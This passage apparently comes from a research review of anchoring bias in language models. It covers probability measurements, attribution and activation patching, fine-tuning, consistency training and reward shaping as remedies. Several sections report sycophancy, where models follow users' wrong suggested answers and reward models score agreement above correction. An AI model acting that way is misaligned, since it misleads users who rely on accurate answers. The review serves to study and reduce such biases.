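Repeated sampling can reveal such shifts, but small ones take many runs to detect. About 50 runs with each prompt give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent, while a rise from 1 to 2 per cent needs about 2,300. Reading the probabilities directly takes far fewer runs, but not every developer makes them available.

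OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-4.1, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses them to examine a piece of creative writing that the model marked lower when the prompt gave details of earlier attempts. The probability that the mark would begin with 4 rose from 7.4 per cent without those details to almost 100 per cent with them, whatever the earlier score. The first digit is a coarse measure because it can't distinguish 4.2 from 4.5. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same details hardly changed either the mark or the probability of its first digit, but this result also comes from a single text.

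### Probabilities for 101 answers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Felipe Valencia-Clavijo, November 2025, later revised) measures how an anchor changes the log-probability of a much wider range of answers, every whole percentage from 0 to 100. It tests six small, old open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, Falcon-RW-1B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B.

The prompts resembled the original wheel experiment. One stated that a spinner had stopped at a number, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for a guess. The others asked about South American, English-speaking, EU and French-speaking countries. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the original question about African countries from the overall results because it was probably in the models' training data. Each question appeared with anchors of 10 and 65, and also with another pair 55 apart, such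 as 35 and 90.

The probability-weighted average was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons. The rises ranged from 1.5 points in Phi-2 to 53 in Llama-2-7B, almost the full gap between the anchors. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median rise across models was 7.2 points. That is an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the wheel experiment.

The models knew very little about these questions. South American countries make up about 6 per cent of UN members, but Gemma-2B's average was 23 per cent after an anchor of 10 and 52 per cent after an anchor of 65. The experiment therefore shows how anchors affect uninformed models, but it does not test whether anchors shift the probabilities of a model that knows the answer.

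The significance tests are hard to interpret. They treat the 101 log-probabilities from one pair of prompts as separate observations, a weakness that Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges. They also test whether the log-probabilities rose or fell on average, not whether higher answers became more likely relative to lower ones. An anchor that made every percentage equally less likely would produce a significant result without favouring any answer. The 53-point rise in Llama-2-7B, however, did not count as significant.

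### How much the anchor contributes

Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to each answer's log-probability, using a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in 1965. The Banzhaf value of one part of a prompt is how much adding that part changes the log-probability, averaged over every combination of the other parts.

Suppose a prompt has only two parts, an anchor and a question, and the log-probability of the answer "60%" is

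- −6 with neither part
- −5 with the anchor alone
- −4 with the question alone
- −2 with both.

Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 1 when the question is absent and by 2 when it is present. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average of these two increases, 1.5. A rise of 1.5 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 4.5.

The prompts in the experiment had four parts: an opening sentence, the comparison question, the final question and the number itself. The three parts other than the number can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and each Banzhaf value for the number is the average change from adding it to these combinations. The first version of the paper called these averages Shapley values, but Shapley values weight combinations differently depending on their size, whereas these averages weight them all equally.

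The revised paper emphasises that answers can shift without a larger contribution from the anchor. To measure the change in contribution, Valencia-Clavijo averaged the anchor's Banzhaf values over all 101 answers and subtracted the low anchor's average from the high anchor's. The last column below expresses this difference as a multiplier, where 1 means no change.

| Model and countries in the question | Anchors | Weighted average after low anchor | Weighted average after high anchor | Change in anchor's contribution |
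|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, South American | 10 and 65 | 23.4 | 52.1 | × 11.5 |
| Gemma-2B, French-speaking | 35 and 90 | 35.7 | 71.3 | × 1.0 |
| Phi-2, English-speaking | 10 and 65 | 21.3 | 23.5 | × 3.6 |
| GPT-Neo-125M, Asian | 10 and 65 | 46.9 | 55.9 | × 0.7 |

Gemma-2B's estimate on the question about French-speaking countries doubled, while the anchor's average contribution stayed the same. Phi-2's estimate barely moved, although the anchor's contribution rose sharply. GPT-Neo-125M's estimate rose in all ten comparisons, but the anchor's contribution fell in eight of them.

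This seems paradoxical, because the two prompts differed only in the number, but the averaging can explain it. Suppose a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50 and subtracts 1 from every answer below 50. The estimate would rise a good deal, but the anchor's average contribution across all the answers would be zero. The average reflects whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, so a shift from low percentages to high ones can cancel out. Comparing the anchor's contributions to high and low answers would be a better test.

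Some of the eight combinations are also strange prompts. With the other three parts missing, the prompt is little more than the number twice, followed by a full stop and a question mark. Only one of the eight changes involves an otherwise complete prompt. The Banzhaf value describes only how the output depends on the prompt, as Valencia-Clavijo points out, so it can't show which internal computations produce the shift.

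### Restoring one internal state at a time

Researchers can investigate those computations by changing a model's internal state while it runs. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activation patching replaces a chosen activation with one from a different run. Huang and colleagues used it to trace anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three steps:

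1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, including the anchor, and the experimenter saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, before the first layer. This changes the probabilities of the possible answers.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the experimenter puts back the saved activation for one token at one layer. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual.

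If the restored run gives nearly the same probabilities as the clean run, the restored activation carried information that the prediction depended on. Huang and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. If the divergence from the clean run is 0.8 with the noise and 0.2 after restoring one activation, that activation scores 0.6. Repeating this for different tokens and layers maps where the information matters.

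In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the early layers and hardly at all beyond the middle of the model's 32 layers. Their effect was clearest in the attention parts of the early layers. In the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, they mattered less than the subject of the second question. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow process.

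The maps come from only ten questions, six two-step and four with numerical priming, which Huang and colleagues chose from questions on which the model had shown anchoring. Without comparison questions on which it did not anchor, we can't tell whether the maps are specific to anchoring or would look the same for any number the model reads. The noise garbles a word instead of replacing it with a different anchor, and the divergence counts changes in any direction, so a word can score highly because the model needs it to understand the question.

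The anchor's position could also matter only in early layers because attention copies information from there to later positions, including the last one, where the model produces its answer. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's position comes too late to change the answer, even if the copied information still shapes it in later layers. The maps may therefore show when information leaves the anchor's position rather than when the anchor stops influencing the answer.

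### Ranking the connections

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, from June 2026, follows the anchor's influence along the connections between a model's parts. Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of their 100 questions had nine options, and a sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number in this sentence with a string of Xs of the same token length, so any difference in results should come from the number.

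The model's choice was scored as the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the anchor. A fall in this score means the model favours the anchor option more, relative to the correct one. The average fall ranged from 0.12 for low anchors in the base Llama model to 7.10 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. A fall of 7.10 divides the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by about 1,200.

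Activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, which is impractical because a model has so many. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from a few runs. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in the signal between the control and anchored prompts by the score's sensitivity to small changes in that signal. If the signal changes by 0.5, and the score falls by 0.8 for each unit of change, the estimated effect is −0.4. Sensitivity measured at a single point can mislead when the relationship between signal and score isn't a straight line, so the most reliable version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

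The next step was to check the ranking. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. They then calculated

share recovered = (score with top connections kept − score with none kept) ÷ (score in the control run − score with none kept)

If the score is 3 in the control run, 1 with no connections kept and 2.8 with only the top 5 per cent kept, the top 5 per cent recover 1.8 ÷ 2, or 90 per cent, of the difference. The table shows how much of the difference the top 5 per cent recovered for each source of the ranking. A value above 100 per cent means the score overshot the control run's score.

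| Model tested | Anchor | Ranking from same model and anchor | Ranking from opposite anchor | Ranking from other version of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 92% | 99% | 29% |
| Qwen, base | High | 100% | 99% | 110% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Low | 89% | 174% | 186% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | High | 107% | 46% | 88% |
| Llama, base | Low | 68% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama, base | High | 86% | 87% | 100% |
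| Llama, instruction-tuned | Low | 41% | 81% | 17% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | High | 86% | 64% | 57% |

In seven of the eight cases, a model's own top 5 per cent recovered at least two-thirds of the difference, while a random 5 per cent recovered almost nothing. The anchor's effect on this score therefore depends heavily on a small part of the model. Ranking whole components, such as single attention heads, worked less well than ranking connections. Averaged over selections of every size, the share recovered was 0.36 to 0.71 for components and 0.92 to 0.97 for connections with the best method.

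The models use much the same connections to process high and low anchors. Within each model, about two-thirds of the top-ranked 5 per cent of connections were the same for both, and their distribution over the layers was almost identical. A remedy aimed at these connections might therefore work for both kinds of anchor, but the overlap is only partial. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, connections found with low anchors recovered less than half of the effect of high anchors. The ranking is also imperfect, since the instruction-tuned Llama model's response to low anchors depended more on the connections found with high anchors than on those found with low anchors.

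Instruction tuning left the anchoring effect in roughly the same layers, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model shared about 65 per cent of their top connections. But connections from one version did not always work in the other. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own connections recovered 92 per cent of the difference, while those from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 per cent. A developer who suppressed anchoring by altering particular connections would need to check them again after any further training.

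The effect was in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. The Llama result agrees with where Huang and colleagues located anchoring in the same instruction-tuned model, but the Qwen result suggests that anchoring occurs deeper in some models.

The score covers only two of the nine options, and it doesn't always follow the estimate closely. With high anchors, the correlation between the fall in the score and the shift in the weighted average was 0.75 for the base Llama model but only 0.18 for the instruction-tuned one. The anchor was always among the options, so the connections might partly serve to match a number in the text with the same number in a list, which is useful in other tasks. The experiment did not test what else these connections do, so it's unclear whether a developer could disable them without harming the model.

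Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce biases by changing a model's internal states. They compared activations under prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and used the difference to steer the model away from the shortcut as it ran. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, so most of the bias remained. Anchoring belonged to a group of judgment biases that needed strong changes in early layers, and steering against this group lowered a Qwen model's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points. The prompts for this group gave advice about how far to trust similar past examples, so the steering may have changed the model's response to that advice more than its response to an anchor.

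### Testing whether susceptibility is gone

A model that no longer anchors may still hold the irrelevant number in its activations. It has to, because the user might ask about the number next. Evidence of removal must therefore come from the number's effect on estimates. Four results together would make a strong case:

- Answers are the same after high and low anchors.
- The probabilities behind the answers are the same too.
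- The effect does not return under new wording, in other answer formats or on unfamiliar questions.
- The effect does not return quickly after light retraining.

Researchers usually test only the answers, as Bose did for gpt-oss-120b. Testing the probabilities as well requires a standard of comparison, because almost any change to a prompt alters them slightly. The experimenter could change another irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the slot machine, and check whether changing the number has a larger or more consistent effect. Ratios between the probabilities of different answers are more informative than the average answer, because a confident model's average barely changes even when an anchor makes a rival answer several times as likely. *Anchors in the Machine* and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* measured probabilities in ordinary models, but neither compared them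 before and after a remedy. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured probabilities for GPT-4.1, but they tested their warning on a different text and judged it only by the marks.

The answer format can matter as much as the wording. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tested the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 100 questions. With nine answer options, low anchors lowered the estimate and high anchors raised it on 66 questions. With two options, this happened on only 2, and on average the estimates moved in the opposite direction. A researcher who had used only two options might have concluded that the model doesn't anchor. Jhang likewise found different indices for single and weighted estimates. Neither result comes from models fine-tuned against anchoring. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models this way and tested them on new questions, but only from the same benchmark and in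 the same format.

For the retraining test, an experimenter would take a model that had passed the other three tests and fine-tune it briefly on examples without anchors. If anchoring came back, the remedy had probably suppressed the tendency without removing it. Fine-tuning on examples that reward following an anchor would give a less clear result, because it could teach the habit afresh. The experimenter would have to compare how quickly anchoring returned with how quickly the model learned an equally arbitrary habit, such as moving its estimates away from the anchor. If anchoring took 20 examples to return and the new habit took 500 to learn, much of the old tendency had probably survived. No published study seems to have run this test for anchoring.

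## Whether fine-tuning and reward shaping remove the effect

Instructions and longer reasoning don't change a model's parameters, so the tendency to anchor can return when the prompt changes. Training does change them and could remove the tendency, but it could also suppress anchoring only on questions like those in the training data.

### Where the bias comes from

Knowing which stage of training produced a bias could help developers remove it, and early evidence suggested that the stage was post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4. Anchoring was not one of the three, and the models are now several generations old.

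To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed, and scored the 12 models on 32 biases. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar scores if the instruction data produced the biases, while models built from the same pretrained model should have had similar scores if pretraining did.

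The scores followed the pretrained model more closely than the dataset. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models each way and measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more the members of a group resembled each other than they resembled outsiders. The result was 0.10 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.03 for grouping by dataset. Both values are low, so neither grouping describes the models very well. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't show that the pretraining text was responsible.

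The evidence on anchoring alone is more limited. In the test, a model chose what share of a resource to allocate to a purpose, with or without first being asked whether it intended to allocate more than, say, 74 per cent. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the extra question made no difference.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Scores in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 |
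| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 |

On average, the T5 models scored about 0.11 higher than the OLMo models, while swapping the dataset changed the average by only 0.03 or 0.04. But two T5 models that differed only in their random seed were 0.30 apart, and with six runs of each pretrained model, the 0.11 gap could be due to chance. The third T5 model trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.01, so a researcher who had trained only that model might have concluded that training on Tulu-2 removed anchoring.

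Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may need to intervene during pretraining to reduce biases. A bias that originates in pretraining doesn't necessarily require this, since later training can override what a model learned earlier. But its origin does suggest that ordinary instruction tuning won't remove it by accident.

Instruction tuning did not remove anchoring in either of two model families compared in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. The paper reports how far a slot machine's number moved the model's probability-weighted average answer, as a share of the range of answer options. The options ran roughly from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the shifts produced by the two anchors gives an approximate anchoring index. This index rose from 0.25 in the base Qwen model to 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version, and hardly changed in Llama, from 0.08 to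 0.09.

In the instruction-tuned models that Owusu and Feldman tested, 78 to 86 per cent of shifts after a high anchor went towards it, but shifts after a low anchor went towards it only slightly more often than chance. Low anchors still moved the probabilities, though in a less consistent direction, which looks more like instability than resistance. The distilled Llama model, which had different post-training, moved towards low anchors 92 per cent of the time.

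Post-training also made confidence a better predictor of which answers would resist anchoring. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, about 1 percentage point less of the probability moved in the base models, which could be due to chance. The reduction was 8 points in the instruction-tuned models and 7 in the distilled ones. Less confident answers remained susceptible after post-training. The comparison is cleaner for Llama than for Qwen, because the distilled Qwen model came from a version specialised in mathematics.

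### Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations

None of that training targeted anchoring. Huang and colleagues tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the models' own unbiased conversations from SynAnchors. They made three passes through the training examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

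The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7 per cent (34 of 98) to 33.3 per cent (32 of 96) in Llama and from 40 to 37 per cent of 100 questions in Qwen. The whole improvement came from the priming questions. On the two-step questions, the number anchored stayed at 23 of 60 for Llama and 26 of 60 for Qwen. The average index stayed at 0.394 for Llama and moved only from 0.463 to 0.464 for Qwen.

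It is odd for an index to stay the same to three decimal places, since a fresh set of random answers should change it slightly. Huang and colleagues merged the old results for the training questions with new results for the test questions, which may explain it. The numbers don't match an accompanying note that describes the results as covering only the test questions. For example, 27.5 per cent of Qwen's priming questions counted as anchored after training, which is 11 of 40, and there are only 40 priming questions in all.

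Merging the results for training and test questions can hide a large effect. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions were in the training set, and 40 per cent of each set showed anchoring before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed anchoring from the 20 test questions but left the training results unchanged, the merged share would fall only from 40 to 32 per cent. Huang and colleagues don't give the size of the split, so readers can't calculate the effect on the test questions.

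The training was also small, using at most 100 questions. If the unbiased conversations contained no anchors, as the name suggests, they gave the models no practice in disregarding one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning removes anchoring, and it is only weak evidence that fine-tuning can't.

A larger experiment on a different bias was much more successful. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, studied extrapolation bias, the tendency to give recent changes too much weight in a forecast. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA on about 30,000 examples that each paired a series of numbers with the rational forecast as the target. Training cost a few hundred dollars.

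The test for overreaction was whether upward revisions of a forecast tended to be followed by forecasts that were too high. A coefficient of 0 means they did not, and a negative coefficient means overreaction. For series with no persistence from one period to the next, the coefficient was −0.456 before training and −0.073 afterwards, on series the model had not seen. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, so more than a third of the original overreaction could remain.

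The difference in scale might explain why Gao and colleagues succeeded where Huang and colleagues saw little change, but there are other possible reasons. A forecasting model can apply one rule to every new series. No such rule gives the number of fjords in Norway or the water used to grow avocados, so on those questions a model can only learn to ignore the anchor. The test series also had the same format as the training series. By the tests for removal, this experiment shows that the answers improved within one kind of task, but not what would happen with different wording.

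### Background facts and the priming measure

Huang and colleagues got the worst result of any remedy they tried on the priming questions, the same questions that account for the whole gain from fine-tuning. When they added helpful background facts to the prompt, the share of Llama's priming questions that counted as anchored rose from 29 to 62.2 per cent, and the average relative change in the answers rose from 0.27 to 0.45. Taken at face value, extra knowledge made the model far easier to anchor, which would be a serious problem for the view that models anchor because they lack knowledge.

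The priming measure can't support that conclusion, because it counts any change in the answers, whatever the cause. Suppose a model estimates 50 when it sees only the question. Adding a background fact improves its estimate to 90, and adding a slot machine's number has no effect. If the prompt with both the fact and the number is compared with the question alone, the relative change is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The question then counts as strongly anchored, although the fact caused the entire change.

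Huang and colleagues don't specify whether the comparison prompt also contained the background fact. If it did, new knowledge alone can't explain the rise. But a model that tries to calculate with a number from that fact may give more varied answers, which would raise the average relative change even if the anchor had no effect.

The two-step questions avoid most of this problem because the background fact appears with both the high and the low anchor, so its effect on the level of the answers should largely cancel out. Among these questions, the number showing anchoring rose from 23 to 26 of 60 in Llama and fell from 26 to 23 in Qwen. These results give no reason to think that background facts cause or remove anchoring.

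### Teaching the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training directly trains a model to disregard part of a prompt. Researchers have developed it mainly for cues, meaning text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, typically a user's remark that the answer is probably B. The habit of going along with such remarks is called sycophancy.

In the simplest version of this fine-tuning, the developer asks the model a question without a cue and saves its answer, then adds a cue to the question and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. For anchoring, the saved answer would be an estimate made without an anchor, and the cue would be a number from a slot machine. The method needs no correct answers because the targets are the model's own answers. For the same reason, it can't correct a mistake that the model already makes without an anchor.

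Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 this way on 10,000 examples in which a user suggested an answer picked at random, so the suggestion was sometimes right. They tested the model on new sets of questions, with the trained cue and eight others. A control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to questions without cues. The table shows how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it, except in the rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of options, which show the share of answers that changed.

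| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86 per cent and the average effect of the untrained cues by 37 per cent. The cue most like an irrelevant anchor was an irrelevant fact, such as that option B starts with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Its effect fell by more than half. But this wasn't anchoring, because the answers were options on a list rather than estimates.

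The gains carried over to some untrained cues but not to the order of the options, perhaps because, as Chua and colleagues suggest, there was no piece of text for the model to ignore. Variety in the training data also mattered. The main training set, which used many paraphrases of the user's suggestion, reduced the average effect of untrained cues by 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the training used only one wording. A developer who trained a model only on slot machines should therefore expect less protection from dice totals or from old figures in a document.

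In the control, training GPT-3.5 on its own answers to questions without cues lowered the average effect of the untrained cues by only 12 per cent. This result is relevant to the experiment by Huang and colleagues, whose models received roughly this kind of training if their unbiased conversations contained no anchors.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, extended the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also applied it to a model's internal states. This version trains the model so that its activations for a prompt with a cue resemble those for the same prompt without one. To see how much this could achieve, they first used activation patching on the small model Gemma 2 2B, which raised the share of questions on which it resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. Training the model to produce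 such activations by itself raised the share to only 64 per cent.

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well, but they changed the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match answers, its activations with and without the cue moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. A model can therefore give the same answer with and without the cue but compute it differently. This difference alone isn't evidence of hidden susceptibility, because a model may need to represent a remark it has learned not to follow. Irpan and colleagues also warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test couldn't detect this, because the user's suggestion was always wrong.

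### Correct cues, moved cues and leftover errors

Gupta, Zhang and Jin came close to testing whether training removes anchoring in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training on the same 1,213 questions. Three kinds teach the model to match its answers, its activations or its attention across prompts with and without a cue, which was always a suggested answer placed before the question. The fourth uses reinforcement learning.

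All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. In Gemma, two methods removed at least three-quarters of the effect and the other two removed about half. The methods helped less on five types of cue that the models had not been trained on, and training Llama on matched answers made almost no difference on these cues.

The methods also failed to teach the models when a cue is worth following. Gupta and colleagues gave models either a correct or a wrong cue on questions they had got wrong without one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. When the researchers changed the training targets to account for whether the cue was right, the models kept more of the benefit of correct cues but also followed more of the wrong ones.

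This criticism is partly unfair to the method. A bare remark that the answer is B contains no sign of whether it is true, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging it. But a prompt containing an anchor may attribute the number to a random-number generator or to a reliable source, as Jhang's prompts did. A model could learn to use that information, so if it failed to separate good anchors from bad ones, it would be easier to blame the training.

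Moving the cue restored much of its influence. Training the model to match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the effect when the cue came at the end of the prompt. Late cues are stronger, but that explains only part of the difference. Among cues that the original Llama model had followed at similar rates, matching activations removed 82 per cent of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17 per cent when it came after them. Varying the cue's position during training made the method that matches answers work at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama it halved the gain for cues at the beginning.

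Consistency training weakened the cues' effect but did not remove it. The susceptibility returns when a sentence in the prompt is moved, and a few attention heads still carry a cue's influence to the answer, as they did before training. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values from a prompt without the cue, they corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused in the trained models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent.

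It is less clear whether the improvement lasts through further training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models for another 125 steps on harmless instruction data, and the Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 per cent of their improvement. But the original model also followed cues more often after the same fine-tuning. When the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was within the variation between runs. So the gains may last about as well as the model's other behaviour, though the margins of error are wide.

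They also found that on up to a fifth of prompts, the answer indicated by a model's first token differed from the answer it went on to write. This is a problem for any test based on probabilities, because an experimenter who reads only the first token's probabilities could find an effect that doesn't appear in the written answer, or miss one that does.

### A reward for paired answers

Fine-tuning shows a model which answers to give. Reinforcement learning only scores the answers it produces, so the result depends on the design of the score. Designing the score to favour a wanted behaviour is known as reward shaping. To discourage anchoring, a developer could ask each question twice, with a high and a low anchor, and calculate

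reward = 1 − average error − *λ* × gap

The average error is the mean distance of the two answers from the true value, and the gap is the distance between the two answers. Both are expressed as fractions of the true value. *λ* (lambda) is the weight given to the gap.

Suppose the true value is 100 and *λ* is 0.5. A model that answers 80 after the low anchor and 120 after the high one has an average error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, so its reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that answers 80 both times has the same average error but no gap, so its reward is 0.8. As intended, the model that does not anchor gets the higher reward, although it is no more accurate.

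The problem arises when anchors are informative. Two hypothetical models would both estimate 80 without help. One ignores random numbers but adopts figures from a reliable source, while the other ignores every figure in the prompt. The developer tests both models with the random numbers 50 and 150, then with figures of 95 and 105 from a source that is usually within 5 per cent of the truth.

| Behaviour | Random numbers | Reliable source, *λ* = 0.5 | Reliable source, *λ* = 2 |
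|---|---|---|---|
| Uses reliable figures, ignores random ones | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Ignores every figure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the anchors are random numbers, both models answer 80 each time and earn the same reward. Training only on irrelevant anchors therefore doesn't favour the first model over the second, and ignoring every figure may be simpler to learn.

Adding reliable figures helps only if the penalty is small. The first model answers 95 and 105, with an average error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.10, so its reward is 0.95 − 0.10*λ*. When *λ* is above 1.5, the model that ignores good evidence gets a higher reward, 0.80, although its answers are four times as far from the truth. Ignoring supplied figures would be even worse when the prompt contains reference data, because the model would also disregard a company report that states last year's revenue.

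A better design would apply the gap penalty only to pairs that differ in an irrelevant number. Where the figures come from a reliable source, the reward would depend on accuracy alone, giving the first model 0.95 and the second 0.80. The training set should also include prompts that state the answer next to a random number. Even then, a model might learn to ignore numbers near the words "slot machine" or "random" and still follow an unlabeled outdated figure. The developer would have to test for that with sources and wordings not used in training.

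### What reinforcement learning has done for other cues

Rate matching, the fourth method that Gupta and colleagues tested, closely resembles this reward. Imran and colleagues proposed rate matching earlier in 2026. It samples many answers to each question and rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. On Llama, it removed nearly all of the trained cue's effect, carried over best to untrained cues and depended least on the cue's position. Of the four methods, it came closest to removing the effect, but it reduced the influence of correct cues at least as much as that of wrong ones.

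On Gemma, part of the method's apparent success came from a bias towards answering D. The trained model answered D to 54 per cent of questions when given no cue, and a model with this bias will seem to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for the bias, the method removed only 18 per cent of the effect for cues just after the answer options, and 10 per cent for cues at the end of the prompt.

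Rewarding accuracy instead of consistency might avoid both problems. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on cues that named the correct answer half the time and rewarded only correct answers. The models continued to perform well when the cue was right. This is encouraging because the training never rewards a model for ignoring a good cue, but the method requires correct answers for every training question.

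Developers often lack correct answers to train on, so they use a reward model, which is a second model trained to score responses as people would. This can strengthen the habit they want to remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which public reward models scored 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score.

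Correcting the reward model itself has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the internal signal that separates agreement with a user's suggestion from disagreement. The test measured how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. For one model based on Llama, the rate fell from 50 to 36 per cent on a set of general-knowledge questions but rose from 76 to 89 per cent on school mathematics.

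No published study seems to have used reward shaping to reduce anchoring. Results for suggested answers are a poor guide to how well it would work, because a model can only accept or reject a suggested answer, whereas an anchor can shift its estimate by any amount. Gains have also varied widely between cues within the same model. The experiment still seems worth running because an anchor, unlike the order of two options, is a piece of text that a model could learn to disregard.
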